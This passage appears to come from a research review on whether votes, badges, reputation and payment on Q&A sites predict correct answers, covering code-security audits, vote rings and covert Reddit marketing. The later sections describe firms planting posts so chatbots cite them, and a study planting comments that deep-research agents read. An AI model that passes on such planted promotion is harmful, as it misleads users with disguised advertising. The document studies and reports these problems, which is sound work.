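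Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman also studied a change in Stack Exchange's rules. In August 2009, the network stopped listing tied answers from oldest to newest and began to order them at random. By comparing votes before and after, they estimate that even a slightly higher position can make an answer up to 30 per cent more likely to get a vote. Before the change, that advantage went to whoever answered first, which gave people who wanted points another reason to answer quickly.

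In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) analysed votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities. Voters tended to choose answers that were high on the page, that made up a large share of the page's words, or that the asker had accepted. They were more likely to choose an answer after its acceptance than before, even though accepting an answer does not improve it. These cues predicted votes better when a question had more answers, perhaps because people are less willing to read many answers carefully.

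This evidence is correlational, and long answers may win votes because they are more thorough, but the evidence is consistent with the experiments. If voters rely on an answer's position, its length and the tick beside it, they are probably not checking whether it is secure.

### Badges

The clearest pattern in the data on badges is that activity rises before users earn a badge and falls afterward. Anderson and colleagues found this pattern in Stack Overflow's records, and their model predicts the rise. Goes and colleagues (2016), whom Jiang cites, likewise found that contributions increased in the short term and declined after users reached a symbolic reward.

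The pattern is less conclusive than it looks because such graphs line up users' histories by the day each user crossed the threshold. A user is more likely to cross it during a busy week than a quiet one, so activity would peak around that day even if nobody cared about the badge. A comparison group without the badge would solve this problem, but most earlier studies had none, according to *Harnessing Natural Experiments to Quantify the Causal Effect of Badges* (Kusmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2017).

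Kusmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez studied badges that Stack Overflow introduced about two years after the site launched. Each badge rewarded doing something for the first time: editing the description of a topic tag, offering a bounty on one's own question, or offering one on somebody else's. They measured how much users' behaviour changed when each badge appeared, and repeated the measurement for invented badges at random dates to see how much behaviour fluctuates without a new badge.

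Only some of the real badges stood out from these fluctuations. The results suggest that a first-time badge works only when the action itself brings the user little benefit. Editing a tag description, for example, takes effort and mainly helps other people. Offering a bounty on one's own question may bring a needed answer, so a badge adds little. Kusmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez tested only first-time badges, but they suspect the same holds for larger ones. If so, larger badges would mostly affect chores and have less influence on people who already enjoy answering.

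Badges can also discourage contributions. In *Peer Recognition and Content Provision Online*, Han, Li and Wang (2022) studied badges for verified identity and for being a "best answerer" on a question-and-answer platform. They conclude that badges with a strong connotation help readers judge a writer but lead prominent users to contribute less, because they worry about their reputation and privacy.

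### Before and after a new job

If people answer questions partly to impress employers, they should answer less once they have a new job. They might also answer less because the new job keeps them busy. Xu, Nian and Cabral (2020), in *What Makes Geeks Tick?*, separate these two effects by comparing activities that earn reputation with activities that don't. After finding a new job, users reduced activities that earn reputation by 23.7 per cent and the others by 7.4 per cent. If being busy affects both equally, the 16.3-point difference reflects a weaker career motive.

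In their 2014 draft, Xu, Nian and Cabral took employment dates from profiles on Stack Overflow's careers site and selected active American users who changed jobs with a gap of no more than a month. They compared answers, which earn reputation, with edits to other people's posts, which they treated as earning none. Newcomers do earn points for approved edits, but users who can edit without review do not. The final sample averaged 256 answers per person, according to Jiang, so most of its members could probably edit without review.

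The assumption about being busy is harder to defend. Fixing a typo takes a minute and a good answer may take an hour, so a person with less free time might stop answering before they stop editing, even without a career motive. Xu and colleagues report evidence against some other explanations, including that people's skills no longer matched the questions after they changed jobs. The 16.3 points are best read as a rough estimate for very active users who had made themselves visible to recruiters.

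High standing on these sites seems to help people's careers. *Estimating Career Benefits from Online Community Leadership* compares candidates who won and lost elections for moderator on Stack Exchange sites between 2010 and 2020. Winning raised the probability of a job change over the next two years by 4.7 to 12.3 percentage points. But moderators are a tiny group, and the study does not show that ordinary reputation points have the same value.

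The career motive may also have changed since then. Jiang notes that Stack Overflow closed its job board in March 2022 and opened a redesigned one in May 2024. Both upvote experiments took place between those dates, so people responded to upvotes even when the site offered no direct route from a profile to a job.

### Payment

In May 2016 Zhihu launched Zhihu Live, which let users sell tickets to live talks. HKUST (2022), the Hong Kong university where two of the researchers work, describes a study that compared all 2,240 people who hosted a talk over the next two years with similar users drawn from 4,467 who did not. Hosts wrote more free answers in the short term, the opposite of what we would expect if payment crowded out the wish to help, and the quality of their answers did not change. Over the whole period, monthly contributions fell by 18.3 per cent among hosts and by 32.8 per cent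 among non-hosts.

The likely reason is that free answers advertise the talks. HKUST reports that the answers increased both a speaker's audience and the price the speaker could charge. But users chose whether to host, and somebody planning a career as a paid expert might have written more answers anyway. Matching hosts with similar non-hosts cannot fully remove that difference. Payment may also have a different effect where it does not depend on a public reputation. Jiang cites Conti and colleagues (2023), who found that money drew open-source programmers away from tasks that helped their community.

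Direct payment for answers attracts experts but also people who exploit the rules. *Towards Monetary Incentives in Social Q&A Services* (Jan, Wang and colleagues, 2017) examines about 212,000 answers from Fenda, a Chinese app on which experts set a price for a one-minute recorded reply. Other users could listen for about $0.14, which the asker and the expert shared. Verified experts made up less than 0.5% of users but gave about a quarter of all answers, and health was the highest-earning category. Replies on Fenda and Whale, a similar American service, took between 10 and 23 hours on average. Some users asked many questions to collect listeners' fees, and others worked together to make themselves look popular. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of this behaviour the payments caused.

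Quora tested "knowledge prizes", cash rewards that users could attach to their questions, but Jan and colleagues left the site out of their analysis because it had fewer than ten paid answers a month.

### Whether the answers got better

The Google Answers experiment is unusual because trained people graded the answers without knowing what they had cost. In 2005, Chen and colleagues posted 100 questions that people had sent to a volunteer library service. They offered $20, $30, or $20 plus a promised $10 tip, which in some cases depended on a satisfactory answer. They analysed 75 answers, and eight graduates of a course in reference work rated each one for thoroughness, credible sources, clarity and overall quality.

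Neither price nor tips had a detectable effect on quality, and price had no significant effect on length among the 75 experimental answers. Price and length were linked only after Chen and colleagues added 125 answers from the site's archive, where askers had chosen their own prices. People may offer more for questions that need long answers, so the question, rather than the payment, could explain the extra length. With so few answers and a difference of only $10, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement in quality.

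Harper and colleagues (2008) ran a similar experiment and found that paying more did bring better answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the graders explain the difference. Harper's were undergraduates studying English, who may have mistaken length for quality, and they graded the paid answer together with other users' unpaid comments. If they are right, whether payment improves answers depends partly on whether the judge can recognise a good one, which is also a problem for voters.

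The evidence on upvotes is also mixed. Among the 3,327 people who wrote another answer within three weeks, Jiang found no significant change in acceptance, score, length or the amount of code. About 12 per cent of their answers were accepted, and the estimate is consistent with a fall or rise of up to about two percentage points. That rules out a large fall in quality, as far as askers could judge it. In the Zhihu experiment that White describes, a language model graded nearly 13,000 answers. Those by users with extra upvotes were graded higher and were also longer. The model may have given higher grades for length, as Harper's students perhaps did.

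Rewards therefore change how much people write, and there is reasonable evidence that they also affect when people write and which topics they choose. Their effect on correctness is largely unmeasured. Acceptance and score come from the same users who upvoted the certificate trick, and a general quality grade could easily miss its flaw. To find out whether upvotes make answers safer or more dangerous, someone would have to repeat an experiment like Jiang's and have security specialists check the code people wrote afterwards.

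## Audits of answers: score and reputation against correctness

Several research teams have checked existing answers against an outside standard, such as a list of unsafe coding practices or a doctor's opinion, and compared the results with the votes. These audits can show whether an answer is more likely to be correct when it has a high score, was accepted or came from a writer with a high reputation, which matters to anyone who uses those signals to choose text for a model. They cannot show whether points made anybody write worse answers, because nobody assigned the points at random.

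### Java security code

The most detailed audit is *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* by Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), who studied Stack Overflow answers about Java security posted between 2008 and 2017. From over 40 million posts, they kept 25,855 pieces of code that called at least one security function and answered a question with a relevant tag. That was too many to read, so they ran a program that detects duplicated code and read only the 8,690 pieces that had a near-copy elsewhere on the site.

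They labelled the code by hand, using rules from earlier research. Code that matched any rule was insecure, and code that used a security function without matching a rule was secure. The rules cover five areas:

- *SSL/TLS*, the protocols that encrypt internet connections. Code is insecure if it accepts any certificate or server name, or allows an outdated version of the protocol.
- *Symmetric encryption*, where one key both locks and unlocks the data. Outdated methods such as DES break the rules, and so does a key written into the code itself.
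- *Asymmetric encryption*, which uses a public and a private key. The rules reject keys that are too short.
- *Hashing*, which turns data into a short fingerprint. Broken functions such as MD5 are insecure when they protect passwords or signatures.
- *Random numbers*. The generator must be hard to predict and must not start from a fixed value.

An answer counted as insecure if it contained any insecure code. Nearly two thirds of the groups of duplicates were unrelated to security. The remaining groups came from 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones (45 per cent). SSL/TLS was the worst area, with 355 of 505 answers insecure (70 per cent), while only 6 per cent of the answers on asymmetric encryption were insecure.

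The 45 per cent figure applies only to the security code on the site that people had copied. The sampled answers also had more views than the ones left out. Each copy counts separately, so code that appears in 32 answers has sixteen times the weight of code that appears in two. If we count each group of duplicates once, 34 per cent of the security-related groups (326 of 953) were insecure, and another 4 per cent mixed secure and insecure versions.

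### An empty check

The largest insecure group contains 32 copies of what is essentially the certificate trick. A Java app normally runs a checking function that raises an error if no trusted authority issued the server's certificate. The popular answer replaces this function with an empty one, so the app accepts every certificate, including one made by an attacker on the same Wi-Fi network. The connection is still encrypted, but the attacker may be able to read passwords sent over it.

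The safe solution is to get a proper certificate or write code that recognises a particular one, which takes longer and can go wrong in more ways. Fischer and colleagues think many people voted for the insecure code mainly because it is simple and stops the errors. They didn't ask any voters, but it is hard to think of a better explanation. Askers accepted 13 of the 32 copies. One answer warned readers not to use the code in a finished product, six had a comment about the danger, and the other 25 had no warning.

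Some users also copied their own code from one answer to another. One Android expert with 17,700 points posted nine insecure snippets, apparently unaware that they were insecure. In a sample of 103 pairs of answers with code reused like this, 46 did not directly address the question. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the points system encourages this copying. That fits the theory of quick answers, but they did not compare these users with a group that earned no points, and people who see the same question twice may paste the same answer for convenience.

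### What the votes predicted

The insecure answers had a mean score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. Threads with insecure answers also averaged more views, 36,508 against 18,713, though the paper's table gives the first figure as 36,580. A reader who saw only these averages might conclude that voters prefer insecure code.

However, a test comparing the rank order of the scores instead of their means found no difference (p = 0.97). Both results can be true if a few insecure answers have very high scores. Suppose ten secure answers score 5 each, nine insecure answers also score 5, and a tenth insecure answer scores 95. The means are then 5 and 14, even though nineteen of the twenty answers are tied. A typical answer's score therefore gave readers almost no information about its security. The few very popular answers still matter because many people read them and they would pass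 a filter that keeps only high scores.

Insecure answers rank only slightly higher than secure ones by thread views. If we picked one of each at random, the insecure answer would have the more viewed thread about 55 times in 100.

Acceptance and reputation can be compared more directly. In this table, the figures for unaccepted answers and ordinary users were calculated by subtracting from the paper's totals.

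| Answers | Insecure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 239 of 536 | 45% |
| Not accepted | 405 of 893 | 45% |
| By trusted users (at least 20,000 points) | 71 of 208 | 34% |
| By everyone else | 573 of 1,221 | 47% |

Acceptance made no difference. We would expect this under the earlier model if $s$, how much voters reward hidden quality, were close to zero.

The result for trusted users is less clear. The paper's abstract puts their rate of insecure code at 34 per cent, which matches the 71 of 208 in its results, but its introduction gives 26 of 72, or 36 per cent. Either rate is high, and Fischer and colleagues present it as a failure of the reputation system, but trusted users still did better than everyone else. This may be only because they answered fewer questions about SSL/TLS, where insecure code is most common. Within that area, insecure answers came from users with slightly more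 reputation on average (15,695 points against 14,447), although the difference could easily be chance.

### How users reach a high reputation

A high reputation may poorly predict whether an answer is secure, because people earn reputation for other things. *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?* (Wang, German and colleagues, 2021) used data from March 2017 to trace the points of 93,053 users who had at least 1,000 points and more than a year of membership.

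Of these users, 78.5 per cent had earned more than half of their points from upvotes on their answers, and another 13.8 per cent from upvotes on their questions. One user had 38,202 points, 89 per cent of them from a single question with 6,808 upvotes. A popular question often reflects something the asker did not know. The share of users who earn most of their points from questions is probably higher now, because a 2019 rule change doubled the points for question upvotes.

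Points were also spread very unevenly across answers. The median user had written 60 answers, and the highest-scoring one supplied 12 per cent of the user's reputation. The top five supplied 29 per cent. About a third of a typical user's answers earned no points. One accepted answer had collected 27,928 upvotes, worth at least 279,280 points. Only 105 users on the site had more points than that from everything they had posted.

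Reputation is more informative for users with high totals, because a larger share of their points comes from answers. That share rises with total reputation up to about 40,000 points and then levels off. Wang and colleagues found that 22 per cent of 50,000 users with between 100 and 1,000 points had earned most of their points from questions.

Wang and colleagues propose a "v-index", the largest number $v$ such that a user has written $v$ answers with at least $v$ upvotes each. Someone with one famous answer and nothing else would have a v-index of 1. This would fix the problem of lucky single hits, but the index still depends only on votes, so the Android expert's nine insecure snippets could raise it. They did not check whether any of the answers were correct.

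### Other languages and newer data

Voters miss reliability problems as well as security flaws. *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?* (Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues, 2018) compared the code in 217,818 Stack Overflow posts with the way programmers normally use common Java functions, based on more than 380,000 software projects. About 31 per cent of the posts had a possible mistake, such as a missing check or two steps in the wrong order, that could crash a program or make it waste memory. Accepted and upvoted posts were not necessarily more reliable. Many of these mistakes cause trouble only under unusual conditions, so code can work when the asker tries it and fail months later.

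*Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six older security audits on newer data. The six did not include the 2019 study of Java answers, but three of them are relevant to the same question.

The first uses a tool that flags answers in C, C++ and Android code by looking for security-related changes between an answer's first and latest versions. In the newer data, it flagged 7.72 per cent of accepted answers and 6.61 per cent of the others. This gap is only weak evidence that accepted answers are no safer, because the tool raised so many false alarms. When the researchers checked samples by hand, only 11 per cent of the flagged posts were insecure, whereas the original study had reported 91 per cent. The tool may also flag accepted answers more often because people edit them more.

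The second audit searches Python answers for functions that programmers are known to misuse. Users who had posted insecure code did not differ significantly in reputation from those who had not, in either the original 2018 data or the 2022 data. The share of accepted answers with insecure code fell from 9.8 to 2.2 per cent. Some of that fall may come from differences between the samples other than age, because the number of code snippets that met the selection rules fell by more than half while the number of answers rose.

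The third study, which covers C and C++, reported that users with a higher reputation tended to introduce fewer weaknesses. Jallow and Bugiel found the same relationship, but it was too weak to help identify safe answers. Across the three languages, reputation is at best a weak sign that an answer is secure.

### Answers that went out of date

The high mean score of insecure Java answers could partly reflect their age. In the Java sample, insecure answers were in the majority in 2008, 2009 and 2011, while secure ones made up 53 to 59 per cent in the other years. Older answers have also had longer to collect votes, which *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) treats as a bias that researchers must remove before they can use votes to compare answers. In *Understanding Usefulness in Developer Explanations on Stack Overflow* (2026), which covers 59,398 answers, the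 strongest correlate of an answer's "relative usefulness" score was the delay between question and answer (rank correlation −0.50), and faster answers tended to score higher.

Judging answers from 2008 and 2009 by the standards of 2019 also seems unfair in some cases. Of the 17 insecure answers from those years, four used TLS 1.0, whose weaknesses Fischer and colleagues date to 2011 and 2012, so voters could hardly have known about them. Six others accepted every certificate, which was as dangerous then as it is now. Standards have also changed since the audit, which counts TLS 1.1 as secure. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the protocol, retired that version in 2021.

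This distinction matters for judging the voters but not the text, because a model that learns an outdated method gives bad advice today even if the method was once correct.

Stack Overflow users notice outdated answers but seldom repair them. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched for comments containing words such as "deprecated" or "obsolete" and found 52,177 answers. In a sample they checked by hand, the method was right about 75 per cent of the time. They then studied 669 genuinely obsolete answers in detail. Somebody updated the answer in 20.5 per cent of cases and added a new one in 6.3 per cent, after 118 days on average.

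Of the full set, 44.1 per cent were accepted answers, and no asker moved the acceptance to a different answer after the comment. Most of the votes presumably stayed in place too. But 63.8 per cent of the obsolete answers in the detailed sample still worked for people with older systems, so deleting them all would be a mistake.

Of the comments pointing out that an answer was obsolete, 58.4 per cent came within 24 hours of the answer. Zhang and colleagues infer that more than half of obsolete answers were probably obsolete when posted. That holds for the answers in their data, but the data leave out answers that went out of date without anyone commenting, and new answers get more attention than old ones. Among all obsolete answers on the site, the share that were obsolete when posted is therefore probably much lower.

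Security code appears especially hard to correct. Jallow and Bugiel traced 687 Java snippets that an earlier study had labelled insecure in 2016. By September 2023, users had fixed nine of them. People write warnings in the comments, but in data up to 2022, only about 3 per cent of posts with a security-related comment also had an edit whose description mentioned security. The true share of repairs is higher, because most edits have no description. Still, copying an answer without its comments would often leave out the only warning.

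### Health advice

The available evidence on health forums is more encouraging than one might expect, given that readers cannot test medical advice by running it, as they can with code. Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016), in *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, asked eight British doctors and nine other people to rate 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox from Reddit, the parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. The raters scored each thread from 1 (best) to 5 on five questions, including whether the information was accurate, whether it was complete and whether the reader would act appropriately.

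Of 78 complete assessments, 63 scored in the better half of the scale and only three in the worst band. Raters complained of missing information in 18 of 79 assessments and of inaccurate information in 11, and in three cases they thought a reader might endanger someone's health. Reddit's ratings had the widest spread. It received the top mark in 22 per cent of them, against 6 per cent for Mumsnet and 12 per cent for Patient, but also most of the lowest marks, largely because of one thread in which a parent posted a photo of a child's spots.

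The standard here relies much more on judgment than a list of coding rules does. One thread was about whether a five-month-old was too young for deliberate exposure to chickenpox. One doctor gave it a total score of 10, which is good, and another gave it 23, close to the worst possible. The sample is also tiny, and the researchers chose the threads themselves.

Cole and colleagues rated whole threads and found that those with bad advice usually also had replies correcting it. The parent who asked about early exposure concluded that waiting was better. A language model or search tool that takes only one reply from such a thread loses the protection of those corrections. The study did not check whether the highest-voted reply was the best one. According to *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), earlier research found that Reddit upvotes depend partly on how a comment is written.

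*Empowerment of patients in online discussions about medicine use*, an older study of Dutch forums, also found that most posts contained nothing that put readers at risk, and that it was generally unclear where the information came from. A few communities check their members' credentials. *Understanding Health-Related Discussions on Reddit* describes r/askdocs, where moderators verify which members are health professionals, giving readers a sign of expertise that does not depend on votes.

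Even careful readers struggle to judge answers on unfamiliar subjects. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) reports interviews with people who compared pairs of answers to questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit community for simple explanations of difficult topics. Most were computer science graduate students. They could consult Wikipedia and spent about two minutes on each pair, but they found it hard to tell whether answers about history or biology were correct. Ordinary voters on answer platforms probably spend less time than that.

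### Where readers can test the answer

Votes are a better guide to correctness when a bad answer fails immediately. In the Java audit, the largest secure group consisted of 65 near-identical snippets for connecting an Android app to Facebook. Most were relevant but did not solve the asker's problem, and askers accepted only 18 of them (28 per cent), compared with 41 per cent of the snippets that accepted every certificate. The two groups answered different questions, so these rates are not a direct comparison of secure and insecure code. But they suggest that askers reward answers that solve their problem, as the rules intend. Zhang and colleagues' study of obsolete answers is consistent with this, since askers were more likely than other users to report an error from running the code.

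Voters also seem to recognise experience. *Using digital traces to analyze software work* (2025) compared the first answers to different questions and found that people with more experience in the relevant skill received more upvotes. Because every answer was the first to its question, posting before others cannot explain the result. However, the study infers skill from people's history of answering, and they may learn through practice what voters like as well as what is true.

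The evidence on general code quality is mixed. *GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches* (2025) found that better code attracted more attention from the community. However, longer code tended to break more coding rules, and askers appear to like longer answers. In one dataset in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), the accepted answer was the longest 63 per cent of the time.

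A missing acceptance tick is even harder to interpret. On the Stack Exchange site for Ethereum, a system for running programs on a blockchain, the acceptance rate fell from 52.2 to 24.3 per cent, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). Changes in who was asking could account for up to 59 per cent of the fall, and changes in topic for less than 1 per cent. Because the data have no user identifiers, the study cannot tell whether answers got worse or more askers never came back to accept one. A model developer who treated every unaccepted answer as bad would discard a lot of good advice.

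## Reports of vote rings, hidden advertising and machine-written answers

Most people who post insecure code probably think it is fine, but other contributors break the rules on purpose by trading votes with friends, posing as satisfied customers or pasting in text from a chatbot. The evidence for this comes from moderators, journalists, firms that sell these services, and a few studies of public data. It shows how the cheating works but gives little idea of how much text it affects.

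### Vote rings on Stack Overflow

A vote ring is a group of accounts that upvote one another to gain reputation or visibility. Stack Overflow does not publish who voted for whom, so Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021), in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, started from users' reports. In March 2018 they searched two "meta" sites, where members discuss the network's rules and problems, for the phrase "voting ring". They found 8,551 posts and read a random sample of 1,697. Two of the researchers separately labelled 58 posts and agreed on 83 per cent, then one of them labelled the rest.

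Only 74 posts described a type of fraud. The first version of the paper sorts these into six types, and the published version has four. The six are:

- *Vote rings*, in which friends, or one person with several accounts, upvote one another's posts.
- *Bounty gaming*, in which a user steers a bounty to a friend or offers one to attract upvotes.
- *Badge hunting*, in which a group arranges its votes so that a member qualifies for a badge.
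- *Edit gaming*, in which a user makes pointless edits for two points each.
- *Revenge voting*, in which a user downvotes somebody's posts because of a quarrel.
- *Closing rings*, in which several users flag somebody's posts for closure. Members suspected that these existed but were unsure whether they were malicious.

Vote rings came up most often, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues conclude that they are the most prevalent kind of fraud. But the researchers had searched for "voting ring", so posts about vote rings were bound to dominate the sample.

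One user described many students from a single university who posted poor questions from dozens of accounts, answered them from other accounts with mostly plagiarised text, and upvoted the results. Another user answered a question with a bounty and heard nothing for five days. Hours before the deadline, a new account posted a near copy of the answer, and the asker accepted it within minutes. In 2016 a moderator told a user that he had deleted the user's account for taking part in a ring that was "propping up low-quality or incorrect content". False votes have therefore sometimes raised the scores of wrong answers.

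A ring of five friends can give each answer only four extra upvotes, too few to explain the certificate trick's score of 240. Four votes could still get a bad answer past a filter that keeps everything with a score of three or more. The extra votes may also attract honest ones, as the random early upvotes on Reddit did.

### Two ways to find suspicious accounts

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues then looked for cheats in Stack Overflow's public data. They first searched for closed groups. They started with pairs of users who had answered each other's questions, 21,072 people in all, and linked everyone who had answered someone else in the set. A standard algorithm divided this network into clusters whose members dealt mostly with one another. The researchers flagged clusters that had no outside links and showed another suspicious sign, such as members answering one another very quickly or posting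 nearly identical questions.

The second method compares each user's reputation in two copies of the database about three months apart, without considering friendships. It flags anyone who gained far more than the average of about 15 points.

To check the results, the researchers looked up the flagged users' reputation histories on Stack Overflow and counted a user as a probable fraud if the site had ever cancelled votes on that user's posts. The point thresholds in this table are calculated from the paper's rounded average.

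| Reason for the flag | Users flagged | Users checked | Share with cancelled votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed group, at least 8 answers to one another, all within 24 hours | 111 | 111 | 73% |
| Closed group, at least 10 answers to one another, all accepted | 69 | 64 | 69% |
| Closed group with nearly identical questions | 81 | 81 | 41% |
| Gained more than about 435 points in three months | 20,566 | 84 | 61% |
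| Gained more than about 990 points | 7,380 | 87 | 86% |
| Gained more than about 1,965 points | 1,858 | 91 | 87% |

The share averaged 58 per cent for the first method and 78 per cent for the second across all the settings tested. The paper's abstract gives the range as "around 60-80%".

### Why this is not a rate of fraud

That figure is the share of *flagged* users who had lost reputation, not the share of all Stack Overflow users who cheat. The methods flagged few people. The best version of the group method, for example, flagged 111 of 21,072 users, and about 81 of those (73 per cent) were probable frauds. That is 0.4 per cent of the 21,072, but it isn't the rate of fraud, because strict thresholds miss many cheats and the data exclude users whom Stack Overflow has banned outright.

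Cancelled votes are also poor proof of cheating. According to the Stack Overflow help page that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues reproduce, users lose points when the account of someone who upvoted them is deleted, even if that person asked for the deletion. Suppose each voter has a 1 per cent chance of having their account deleted. An honest user with ten upvotes, each from a different person, would have a 10 per cent chance of losing some points, and one with 200 such upvotes would have an 87 per cent chance. The second method selects people with many recent upvotes, so it would produce a high "fraud" rate even if everyone it flagged were honest. A gain of 435 points takes only 44 upvotes in three months, and a good writer can easily earn that many.

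The size of the losses supports the same conclusion. Probable frauds found by the second method had 19,190 points on average and had lost 147, less than 1 per cent. Those found by the group method had 5,501 on average and had lost 260, nearly 5 per cent. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that some removals follow a voter's own request but think this is rare.

They also compared the flagged users with 100 people whose reputation had merely grown faster than average, 7 per cent of whom had lost points through cancelled votes. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because they counted only losses within about three months for the comparison group but downloaded the flagged users' entire histories.

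The group method is more convincing, because it is odd for people to answer only one another, and always within a day, though two colleagues who use the same obscure product might do so. The method flagged 37 such groups, and in 30 of them at least one member had votes cancelled while the group was active or later. In 80 per cent of those 30, Stack Overflow had cancelled some votes before the group posted its last answer. Stack Overflow has therefore probably removed many false votes before a model developer copies the data, but every member had lost points in only 54 per cent of the 37 groups.

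### From Google rankings to chatbot answers

Vote rings are mostly after points, but companies trying to win customers use covert promotion, which is advertising posted as if it were the opinion of an unconnected user. In 2024, the main aim of covert promotion on Reddit was to rank high in Google's results. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* explains that people who distrusted those results were adding "Reddit" to their searches. A service called ReplyGuy offered to automatically mention its customers' products in Reddit conversations.

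By 2026, marketers were also trying to get chatbots to repeat their posts, a practice known as generative engine optimisation (GEO) or answer engine optimisation (AEO). The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* cites Semrush, a search-marketing company, as finding that Reddit was the site ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI tools cited most in May 2026. Some marketing experts now think that mentioning a brand is enough, without linking to its website. Moderators used to catch advertisers by looking for product links with tracking tags, which doesn't work on posts without links.

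The Verge describes a case from a skincare community where somebody asked about a spray for acne. A reply from one account said the writer had not tried that brand but liked a similar spray from another company. It gave the concentration of the active ingredient and said an eczema association had accepted the product. The same account had praised the spray in many other threads, some about unrelated products. A moderator took action against the account and set up a filter to hold posts naming the brand. Neither the company nor the account replied to The Verge, so it is unclear whether the company, a marketing agency or an automated spammer wrote the comments.

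Taken alone, that comment looks like careful advice from a customer, because the writer admits what they don't know and gives a fact that readers can check. The best evidence against it was the account's posting history, which would rarely be available to a model. People cannot always view it either, because Reddit lets users hide their past posts. By August 2025, moderators had noticed bot farms using this option to avoid detection, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21*.

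### Peptides on r/biohackers

The best-known case so far concerns r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs. In late May 2026, its moderators said that companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy were secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up the posts. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies sell some of them for unapproved uses or on the grey market. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* quotes the moderators as writing, "Companies are using us for AEO" (answer engine optimization).

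The moderators banned new posts about both subjects. Love reports in *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* that they moved the discussion to weekly threads. A Reddit spokesperson responded that the company uses human reviewers and automated systems to detect manipulation, and gives moderators tools to identify likely spam accounts.

Moderators can see what accounts post but not who pays them, so their statement is more an informed suspicion than proof, although the motive is plausible. They also blamed the drop in quality on a surge of interest in peptides and on members' growing use of AI. Some of the posts they no longer allow would have come from ordinary people with questions.

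EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* reports that moderators of a business software community banned promotional posts in June 2026 after a wave of marketing. On r/loseit, a weight-loss community, moderators keep a list of brands they suspect of hidden advertising and automatically filter posts that name them. One moderator told The Verge that ordinary people often don't mention the exact brand of a new smartwatch, while advertisers use full product names and always sound positive.

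These rules of thumb can also catch honest posts. A moderator of r/SkincareAddiction, Maya Adivi, told The Verge that she has become more suspicious of small brands in general, although she would like to see more of them succeed. A model trained on the filtered posts may therefore learn less about small brands that did nothing wrong.

A company can also take part openly. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) names Sonos, Spotify and Fidelity among the firms that answer customers and correct errors on Reddit. In one week, the music community r/indieheads found four accounts that its moderators believed secretly belonged to record labels. It then created a verification scheme for labels willing to identify themselves, and dozens have joined. Verification tells human readers who is posting, but a model benefits only if the identification stays attached to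 the text. It is unclear whether the record labels were interested in chatbots or just wanted to reach fans.

### The trade in Reddit mentions

The firms that sell this work describe it openly. One of them, RedRover, advertises "an army of agents" that publish blog articles and Reddit posts to influence both search engines and chatbots, according to the same 404 Media article. In *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, ReachLLM founder Shanzila Ahmed said that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's Reddit posts within a day. Reddit later removed some of these posts, and she responded by continuing to publish, "so that even if it gets removed, there's new content that can get cited."

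Agencies' statements to reporters help establish that the trade exists, but they are also sales talk. An agency gains customers by saying that its posts reach ChatGPT within a day, and it has no reason to mention the posts that were never cited.

*Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) describes a failed experiment by OtterlyAI, which sells services for companies that want to appear in AI search. Over 60 days, OtterlyAI built four Reddit communities and supplied the engagement itself. The communities reached 1,485 subscribers and 240 posts, and OtterlyAI counted 474 citations by AI tools, or about two per post. Reddit then removed all four for content manipulation. OtterlyAI made these counts itself and published the article as marketing, but few firms would invent a ban for breaking the rules. The ban also removed the pages that search tools had been citing, but it would not have changed a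 model already trained on the posts.

None of these accounts measures how much a hidden advertisement changes what a chatbot tells its users. Researchers at Cornell have tested this directly by planting comments in the material that deep-research agents read. The title of 404 Media's article, *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, summarizes their result.

### What Reddit's figures measure

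Reddit reported in July 2026 that its automated systems caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter, and that users' exposure to spam fell by 20 per cent. The company also said that it blocks 23 million views of spam and cancels close to two million inauthentic votes each day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. News reports disagree on whether the 20 per cent fall is relative to a year earlier (the Bloomberg report and Social Media Today) or to the previous three months (Engadget).

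Reddit counted 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, or about 12 million a day. The 25,000 caught each day would be roughly 0.2 per cent of that. The 25,000 figure covers detected spam of every kind, including crude scams that have nothing to do with chatbots.

How much spam gets through depends on the share that Reddit detects, which is unknown. If its systems catch 95 per cent of spam, about 1,300 items a day escape. If they catch half, 25,000 do, and if they catch a tenth, 225,000 do. A rise in detections could mean more spam or better detection. Reddit says it is mainly better detection.

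The fall in exposure has a similar problem, because Reddit presumably cannot count views of spam that it has not recognised. The skincare comment might have gone uncounted if a member had not become suspicious.

Volunteer moderators made more than 52 per cent of all removals of posts and comments on Reddit in the second half of 2025, according to The Star. Of the content that Reddit's own staff and systems removed in that period, 54 per cent was spam.

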